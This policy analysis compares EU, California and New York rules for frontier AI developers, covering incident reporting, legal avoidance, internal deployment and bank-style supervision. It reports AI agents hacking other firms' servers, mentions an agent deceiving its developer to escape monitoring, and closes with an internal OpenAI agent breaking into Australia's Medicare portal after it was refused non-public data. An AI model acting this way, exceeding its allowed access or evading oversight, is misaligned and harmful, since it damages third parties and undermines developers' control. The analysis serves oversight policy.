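The penalties differ much more than the duties. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. In California it would pay at most $1 million per violation. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, but rises to $3 million for later ones.

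### One break-in, three deadlines

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody gets hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million. Under the EU code this would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the agent had seriously disrupted a power grid instead, the deadline would be two days.

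In California, the developer might not have to report the break-in at all. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A less harmful break-in would still count if the agent had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York's 72-hour deadline similarly applies only if an event meets that law's definition of an incident. California's deadline is longer than the EU's, but the bigger difference is in which incidents developers must report.

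Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that OpenAI has already notified the EU under the AI Act of a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A developer in that position could send California a copy of its European report with almost no extra work. But a report can also prompt an investigation, so a developer that volunteers one risks much more than the time it takes to write.

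### Europe starts to enforce while Washington tries to override the states

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models by demanding documents, getting access to models for testing, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Procedural rules for those tests and fines followed on 10 August, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

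The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, saw the requests as a clear change from the previous year's cooperative approach. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests firsthand, but he also has an interest in persuading providers that they need help.

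According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches. In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents, which falls short of accusing them of a breach.

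American state laws face a different threat, *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to pre-empt it.

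Members of Congress have proposed broader changes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Pre-emption therefore doesn't always mean weaker rules, since the Senate draft would replace the states' disclosure laws with a power to block models that neither California nor New York has.

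### Who signed the European code, and did it matter?

By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. No big Chinese developer was among them. TechInformed had noted the same absence among the first signatories a year earlier.

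xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code's other chapters deal with transparency and copyright, and Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes the company's view that parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign anything. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported.

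xAI's choice fits the pattern in consumer products, where developers resisted limits on training data more than cheap safeguards. Copyright rules affect what a company may train on. The safety chapter mostly asks for tests and documents of a kind that leading developers already produced.

Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance either. Meta must still report serious incidents without undue delay, though it hasn't accepted the code's fixed deadlines. Meta is also headquartered in California and has far more than $500 million in revenue, so SB 53 separately requires it to publish a safety framework once it trains a model above the threshold.

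There is little evidence that signing changed any developer's conduct. The hacking incidents that preceded the EU's August requests involved two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Meta. xAI had already signed the safety chapter when Grok began undressing people in photographs, although the chapter mainly concerns much larger-scale harm. Counting incidents would also be unfair to the signatories, because a company that promises to report within five days gives the authorities more to investigate than one that waits, and its candor may make it look more dangerous.

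### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has published a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. For California's SB 53, it wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says it will use this framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy remains voluntary and reflects what the company considers best practice. So Anthropic separates its documents more by legal status than by country.

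The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the danger that an AI system sabotages its developer's work or escapes the developer's control. It also describes how Anthropic ranks models by capability, protects their weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years.

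Early versions of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to hold back a model until the required safeguards were in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It instead opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

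A developer that pauses alone loses business, and its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. A voluntary promise to pause is therefore hardest to keep when competition is fiercest, which is probably also when the public would most want the company to keep it. A government that keeps strict rules when others don't faces much the same problem.

SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not set a limit on risk or require anyone to pause. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law's duties as disclosure and transparency requirements. If Anthropic had put the pause commitment in its compliance framework, it could still have removed the commitment, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

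SB 53 made promises in a compliance framework riskier than promises in a voluntary policy, because the state can punish a developer for breaking a commitment while it is in the framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep the framework close to what the company is sure it can do and leave anything more ambitious in the voluntary policy. This strategy has a limit because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the framework. But that ban doesn't stop a company from openly changing its commitments.

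The EU code goes somewhat further than California on this point. A signatory must decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, and if they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Anthropic signed the code, so it still has such a commitment in Europe. However, each developer writes its own test for acceptable risk, and one whose model failed that test could still release it only outside the EU.

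OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had safety frameworks before California passed its law. OpenAI's dates from 2023, Google DeepMind's from 2024, and the other two from 2025. The frameworks are organised around dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, rather than countries. It is less clear whether all four now keep a separate document for regulators, as Anthropic does.

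A developer could probably meet most of the requirements of all three rules with one well-written set of documents, though the EU would need a fuller version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as a template for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on existing company policies and SB 53. California also lets a developer put its transparency report inside a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model.

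### When one law accepts compliance with another

Regulators could spare developers some of this duplication by accepting compliance with another government's rules. SB 53 allows this only for incident reporting and only for federal rules. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal rule, California treats it as meeting the state's reporting duties for as long as it follows that rule. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California.

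California can still penalise the developer for breaking the federal rule, because doing so also violates SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must withdraw the designation if the federal government weakens the rule until it no longer qualifies.

In September 2026 Congress was still negotiating over draft AI laws, so California had no comprehensive federal statute to designate under the clause, although suitable federal guidance would also qualify. There is no sign that any developer has relied on the clause.

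It would not help the developer in the break-in example, because a report to Brussels doesn't count. If the agent had caused a disaster, the developer would owe separate reports to the AI Office and to California. The EU code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects, but that is different from accepting another government's law.

How well a deference clause works also depends on how the other authority behaves. European supervisors accepted the Office of Thrift Supervision as AIG's group supervisor in 2007, and it failed to stop the swaps that brought AIG down. California's clause compares the wording of the two rules but doesn't require any check that the federal authority reads the reports it gets. By contrast, the Basel Committee's 1992 standards required a host supervisor to consider how the home authority worked in practice.

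New York reduced duplication without deference by rewriting the RAISE Act to match California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments answered Hochul's concern that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail. The two states' requirements can still diverge, because New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* already counts the 72-hour deadline as part of a separate state standard.

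### Did the firms follow the rules, or the rules the firms?

One explanation for the developers' single safety process is that it is hard to split by country. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent gives the same result in Munich and Singapore. A developer that has run the test for one authority saves almost nothing by skipping it for the others, and it would have to pay to maintain a separate, laxer process. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and Siegmann and Anderljung made a similar prediction for documentation and cybersecurity.

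The dates favour the other explanation, that lawmakers wrote down what developers already did. Anthropic's policy is two years older than SB 53 and the EU code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

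Anthropic's statement deserves some skepticism, because companies like to say they were already doing what a new law demands. The legislature also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. For a developer that had published little, SB 53 may have meant a real improvement, but only to the standard of its more careful competitors, not to that of a stricter foreign government.

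Both explanations can be true. The dates account for where the process came from, and non-divisibility helps explain why developers don't maintain a weaker process for less demanding countries. But non-divisibility applies much more to testing than to safeguards, because a developer can vary a filter on a model's answers by location, as X did with Grok's images. Users in some countries may therefore get weaker protection even when the risk assessment is worldwide.

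A better test would be a new, expensive requirement that applied in only one place. The EU's requirement for unredacted model reports comes closest. A developer that began giving California the same full report it sends to Brussels would be levelling up in the strict sense, but neither state's law requires this, and developers have a good reason to withhold the full report, which is to protect trade secrets.

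Pre-emption could provide another test. If Congress cancelled the states' disclosure duties and put nothing similar in their place, developers would still have to write frameworks for the EU, but they could publish much less. A developer that kept publishing might do so because it believed in openness or because the documents already existed. If several developers stopped within a few months, it would be fairly clear that the state laws had kept the documents public.

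## Can a developer avoid a rule by choosing where it trains, hosts or uses a model?

A developer that sells a model in the EU can rarely avoid EU rules by training or hosting the model elsewhere, because most of those rules apply to what it sells in the EU. It can avoid them more easily with a model that only its own staff use, because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers such a model, and the developer could also keep the model out of its European offices.

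### What can move, and how fast

A trained model is a file of numbers, so a developer can move it much faster than the buildings and people that produced it. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a two-terabyte file to another continent in about 27 minutes, while a new data centre takes years to build. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an internal OpenAI estimate that a very large data centre could cost $100 billion.

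The times below are rough estimates for a large developer.

| Stage | Can it move? | Time and cost | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, most easily before it starts | Months if the developer can rent enough chips, years if it has to build | Those of every market where it later sells the model, and California's duties on developers |
| Internal deployment | Yes, by changing which offices have access | Hours, but the excluded staff lose a useful tool | California's; the AI Act's are in dispute |
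| Hosting | Yes, to any suitable data centre with spare capacity | Hours or days, with slightly slower answers for distant users | Those of the customers' countries |
| Sale through an interface | No, but the developer can refuse a country's customers | Immediate, at the cost of their business | Those of each country it serves |
| Release of weights | Anyone with a copy can take it anywhere | Almost free, and impossible to undo | The developer's duties at release, then the law where each user is |
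| Use by a customer | Yes, through a foreign office or service | Often minutes | The customer's own duties, and EU law if people use the output there |

A developer can easily move its hosting, but this does little to avoid a rule that depends on where the customer is. Google once argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because it had processed photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, focusing on the fact that people in Illinois had taken and uploaded the photographs (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*).

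### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A *model* is the trained network. A *system* is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and combines one or more models with an interface and other software. Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, the law applies to:

- providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based;
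- deployers that are based or located in the EU;
- providers and deployers outside the EU, where someone uses the system's output in the EU.

A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even free of charge. The European Commission counts access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model. An American developer that lets a company in Munich send requests to a server in Texas has therefore placed its model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

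The provision on output is meant to stop companies from running a system abroad and sending only the results to Europe. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives preventing circumvention as a reason for it. But the recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output is used there. If an American firm sells an AI-written credit report to a client in Chicago, who forwards it to Munich without telling the firm, the article's wording seems to cover the firm, but the recital suggests a narrower rule. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that EU courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

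A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The Commission says some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. The representative gives the authorities someone to contact in Europe. This helps with a company that wants to keep its European customers, but much less with an anonymous operator that ignores the Act and would presumably not appoint one.

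Releasing a model's weights for download in the EU also places the model on the market, but the developer can't then correct faults in the downloaded copies as it could on its own servers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which introduced the ban on nudification tools, takes this into account. Under its recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system.

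### Lawful ways around the Act

Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of the AI Act but defeats its purpose. They sort it by how much of the Act a firm tries to avoid. A firm may try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim one of its exemptions, or get itself or its product into a category with lighter duties.

To stay outside the rule's scope, a firm could have employees abroad read an AI system's recommendations and make the decisions themselves, then argue that only a human decision had reached Europe. This could cost more than complying. If each review cost $5, 200,000 decisions a year would cost $1 million, while the highest estimate Yew and colleagues cite for making a system comply is €400,000. The firm could save money by having the employees approve everything at a glance, but then it would be harder to argue that they had made the decisions.

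A company could also avoid a rule by claiming an exemption. It could describe a commercial project as scientific research, or release a model as open source while withholding what others would need to use it.

A developer may be able to avoid a more heavily regulated category without moving anything. It could train a model above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 computing operations, then use it to train a smaller one below the threshold that may perform nearly as well. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so the smaller model could still end up in the heavier category.

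Where a developer trains a model matters most for copyright. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues call it an open question whether that law covers training done outside the EU. Under Recital 106, providers should comply wherever they trained the model. A developer might still argue that copying done lawfully in another country did not infringe European copyright, and that a recital can't change this.

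Little avoidance of the AI Act had been documented when Yew and colleagues wrote, so most of their examples come from other fields. For instance, Chrysler designed one of its cars for the 2001 model year so that American environmental rules treated it as a light truck. Regulators can therefore use the paper's categories to look for avoidance, but not to estimate how often it happens.

### A model that never leaves the company

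Internal deployment is the hardest case because a developer may use a model extensively without ever offering it to anyone else. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo, in an analysis last updated in May 2026, also cites METR's finding that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers can use such models to help design their successors, so a rule that applies only once a model is sold may come too late.

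On a narrow reading, the AI Act doesn't cover a general-purpose model until the developer places it on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying something for one's own use in the EU, but Article 2's list of whom the law covers applies the phrase only to systems. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

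Pistillo leans toward a broader reading but calls the question open. Employees seldom use a bare model; they use a system built on one, such as a coding assistant or a research agent. If a developer gives its Dublin office such a tool, it has arguably put a system into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models would also apply.

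The narrow reading could also have the odd result that the Act covers a modest in-house tool built on a specialised model but not the company's most capable model.

However, Recital 97 also contains a passage that looks like the best argument for the narrow reading, though Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote. Under that passage, the duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission treats the converse as true, so internal use that is essential to a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, counts as placing the model on the market.

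A model that only summarises staff meetings is therefore probably outside the Act, while one that screens job applicants in Dublin is probably covered. A model that writes code for its successor is much harder to classify, because its work may be essential to a product that Europeans will buy next year but cannot buy yet.

The developer might call this work research. The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, so a general-purpose model that the legal department also uses would not qualify. The Act doesn't define "scientific". Pistillo suggests borrowing from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes research aimed at a product from experiments done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year.

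By this analogy, training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be scientific research, while using a model to make better use of the company's chips would be product research. Pistillo acknowledges that size is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly for science.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. If internal deployment counts as putting a system into service, this exemption ends when staff start using the system.

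Even the broad reading covers a developer only if it supplies the system for use in the EU, has staff there who use it, or sends its output to staff there. A company could therefore restrict its best model to its American offices. Suppose it has 300 employees in Paris and Dublin, and the model would make each of them 10% more productive. By excluding them, the company would give up about as much work as 30 employees do, which a large developer could easily bear. It would also have to keep the model's output away from its European staff, which is harder if all its offices work on the same code.

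A developer avoids fewer obligations if it later sells the model in the EU. Pistillo points out that a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The gap is therefore widest for a model the company never intends to sell in Europe.

Most of these questions don't arise in California because SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The duty doesn't depend on a sale, a European office or whether the product counts as a model or a system. A developer based in California could not escape it by renting servers in another country. But SB 53 requires fairly little, mainly a framework and regular summaries of risk, while EU law may require much more if it applies at all.

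### Do strict rules drive developers away?

AI companies have often warned that regulation affects where they choose to operate. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned rules. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's code of practice. In 2025, it told the British government that companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

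The second warning, made in a consultation on copyright, is more plausible because it was about training. A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a country with a strict training rule may lose the data centre while the developer keeps its customers there. However, the companies that give these warnings also want lighter rules, and their statements don't show that anything has moved.

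Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Firms that completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial of new products, received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Some or all of that difference may reflect the quality of the firms that completed testing rather than the effect of the sandbox. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors considered clear rules the main driver of growth in digital assets. But clear rules aren't necessarily strict, and AI developers may not view rules as these investors do. This evidence suggests that regulation doesn't always drive business away, but it doesn't show how AI laboratories respond to safety rules.

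The data on founders are also inconclusive. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for technology companies, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but they may not actually move. Britain also had no comprehensive AI law for them to escape, and Tech Nation pointed to shortages of AI talent and of capital for growing companies.

No public dataset seems to show how many AI laboratories or data centres have moved because of AI rules. A researcher would have to look at new projects as well as closures, since a company can build its next data centre elsewhere.

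Other costs probably matter more for the largest projects. OpenAI's $100 billion estimate was for a data centre drawing five gigawatts. Running it at full power for a year would use about 44 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour would change the yearly electricity bill by about $440 million. Writing a safety framework and testing models should cost far less than that, but a rule that barred a developer from using valuable training data, or made it pause, could cost more.

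Capital and talent also influence where firms develop AI. Abiri reports that the United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. In work that Abiri cites, Bradford blames Europe's technology gap mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Digital regulation imposes costs, especially on small firms, but repealing it would not fix those problems.

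Export controls can also limit a developer's choice of country. The United States restricts where companies can send the most advanced AI chips, so a country with light AI rules still needs access to those chips to attract a frontier laboratory. The controls don't stop all development, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek built a competitive model with chips that were subject to restrictions.

China also shows that strict rules don't necessarily drive developers out of a country. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and the technology company Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a security assessment. Yet companies had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. This is weak evidence for Europe, since a Chinese company that wants Chinese users has little choice but to accept Chinese rules.

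### Rules for the companies that supply computing power

A government could also regulate the owners of the data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies supplying large amounts of computing power protect models from theft, keep records of who uses their chips, check what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

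Heim and colleagues think much of this is technically feasible. Cloud companies already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. They could probably use these to tell whether a customer was training a large model and to estimate how much computing it had used. They would need access to the customer's code and data to see which data it trained on or which safety tests it ran.

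A 2023 US executive order directed the government to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump has since revoked the order.

Such a rule would be weakest where the developer and the supplier are the same company or close partners, as is often the case with frontier AI. Google, for example, would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover computing power that a company supplies to its own laboratory. They also warn that AI work could move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme. Bank lending similarly shifted to countries outside supervisors' cooperation agreements. But data centres are much harder to move than loans, so governments would have more time to respond.

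Regulators who monitor only training would still miss part of the problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the main computing thresholds don't count *inference*, the running of a trained model. A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

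Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use models, and finds that fifteen build on technology that large providers already use. So a government could require a lot from the companies that serve models to its residents. But these methods work best when the provider cooperates, and none is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. A user who retrains an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Some arrangements, such as shared certification and mutual recognition, need several countries to take part.

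Suppose Singapore required every company serving AI models there to identify its business customers and keep logs of what their agents did. If Calder's Singapore branch wanted to avoid the logs, it could ask colleagues in New York to run the agent, or download an open-weight model and run it itself. The Monetary Authority of Singapore supervises the branch, so it could still ask how the branch reached its lending decisions. It would have no such power over a criminal who ran the same open-weight model on a rented server abroad.

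## How could several countries supervise the same frontier developer?

No country yet supervises a frontier developer the way the Federal Reserve supervises Calder. Several authorities test models, the European Commission can fine developers, and the US government has used export controls to get a model shut off, but none of them routinely examines the whole company. Tools from bank supervision could fill part of this gap, but most of them depend on a capable supervisor in the developer's home country, which doesn't exist yet.

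In late August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI and the cyberattacks it could make possible (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, 2026). According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, he added that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of such models. He asked governments to support safe release "as a priority", and the FSB (2026) said it was looking at what it could do within its own mandate.

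The Financial Stability Board's mandate covers finance, so it can't send examiners to an AI developer. But its members supervise the banks that buy its models. If they all expected banks to use a frontier model for important work only after an independent body had tested it, developers would have a commercial reason to submit to testing. This would give supervisors some influence over the models developers sell to banks, but none over those they use internally.

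### Five tools from banking

The table applies five tools of bank supervision to an American developer such as OpenAI.

| Tool | Who could use it | Power it needs | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead supervisor | A US federal regulator | To order changes, and to stop a training run, a release or an internal use | Internal models, training plans, incident logs and unredacted test results |
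| College | The lead supervisor, the EU's AI Office and authorities in other exposed countries | Each member's own powers, and a right to be told | Incident reports at once, and the lead's assessments |
| Minimum standards for market access | The EU, or several countries acting together | To refuse or restrict a model | Proof that the developer has a capable home supervisor |
| Deference | Countries without the staff to test models | To accept another authority's work, and to stop accepting it | How that authority works in practice |
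| Peer review | A panel of supervisors from other countries | To publish its findings, with consequences for a bad result | The supervisor's files, staffing and response times |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that make bank supervision work. The bank doesn't pay the supervisor, so it can't stop paying when they disagree. The supervisor can escalate gradually from asking questions to issuing orders. As a final step, it can act, for example by freezing a product.

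In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, citing bank supervision as a model, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators who can't stop anything are really auditors. They would pay the evaluators from a pooled fund and let them halt a short, published list of actions, such as training runs above a set size or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. A contract could establish this arrangement before any law did. The New York clearing house set a precedent by examining its member banks and expelling failing ones before the United States had a central bank.

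Lawfare describes a more formal proposal, under review at the White House, for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google has suggested that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. That would leave out models a developer never releases, so a lead supervisor that relied on these tests alone would have an incomplete view of the developer's work.

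For now, American oversight is improvised. The government lifted its June export controls on Anthropic after informal negotiations. In August, five senators criticised the government's standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque and asked for a better approach than case-by-case decisions (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). State laws don't fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, but none requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

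Other countries could press for a proper home supervisor by making it a condition of market access, as the Basel Committee did for banks in 1992. The condition would be much more effective if many countries imposed it together. Suppose it cost a developer $300 million a year to meet. Leaving one country where it earned $100 million a year would cost the developer less than complying, but leaving six such countries would cost it more. Even a large group would have no leverage over a developer that doesn't sell in its markets, a limit Ansari notes for national regulation in general. A country that carried out its threat would also lose access to models that its own banks and hospitals might need to defend their networks.

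The countries would also have to agree on a standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. Singapore defines it by the kind of output. So these governments could probably agree fairly soon on which topics a standard should address, but might still disagree about whether it covered a particular model.

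It seems easier for one country to defer to another on tests than on decisions. A test of whether a model can write working malware should give much the same result in London and Canberra, so Australia could accept a British result. But the right response to that result depends partly on how well Australia's own systems are protected, so Australia would want to choose its response itself. It would also need to see how the British ran the test, given how little AIG's formally accepted supervisor turned out to understand about the company's London unit.

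### The network that tests but cannot compel

The nearest thing to a supervisory college today is a network of government AI institutes that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name about a year later to emphasise measurement and evaluation. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia, but not China. They compare testing methods and sometimes test the same models together. In one joint exercise in 2025, they examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks, and how the results varied between languages.

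Joint tests are useful because evaluators can get different results from the same model, depending on the tools and time they give it. Shared methods would make it safer for supervisors to defer to one another. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or report an incident. Its members have only the powers that their own laws give them, and most of the institutes depend on voluntary access. The EU is the main exception, because the AI Office can also enforce the AI Act.

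Compulsory testing doesn't necessarily change this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports agreement across the political spectrum that CAISI is understaffed, so it might miss quite a few deadlines.

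### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

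OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

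News of the incident took about 92 days to reach the people responsible for handling it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the message on. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the prime minister complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive and that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

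No one seems to have had a clear legal duty to tell Australia sooner. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government now plans one for 2027. Australia's general duty to report data breaches covers personal information and falls on the organisation that held the data, so it probably didn't bind OpenAI. California's SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and New York's law wasn't in force. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that at the US federal level, neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents.

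The EU had the strongest claim to be told about the breach. If the code of practice covered it, and OpenAI recognised its agent's part in it on 12 August, a report to the AI Office was due by 17 August. But the agent was internal, and it is disputed whether the AI Act covers internal agents. It also isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI sent the report. Even if it did, the code would not have required the AI Office to warn the Australian government.

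If OpenAI had been supervised by a college with a rule for such cases, it might have had five days to report to its lead supervisor, which would then have had one day to warn the affected country through a contact monitored at all hours. Counting from 12 August, the right people in Canberra would have known by 18 August instead of 19 September, 32 days earlier. The first 54 days would be unchanged, because nobody had yet noticed anything to report. To shorten that period, the lead supervisor would have to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents and require it to look sooner.

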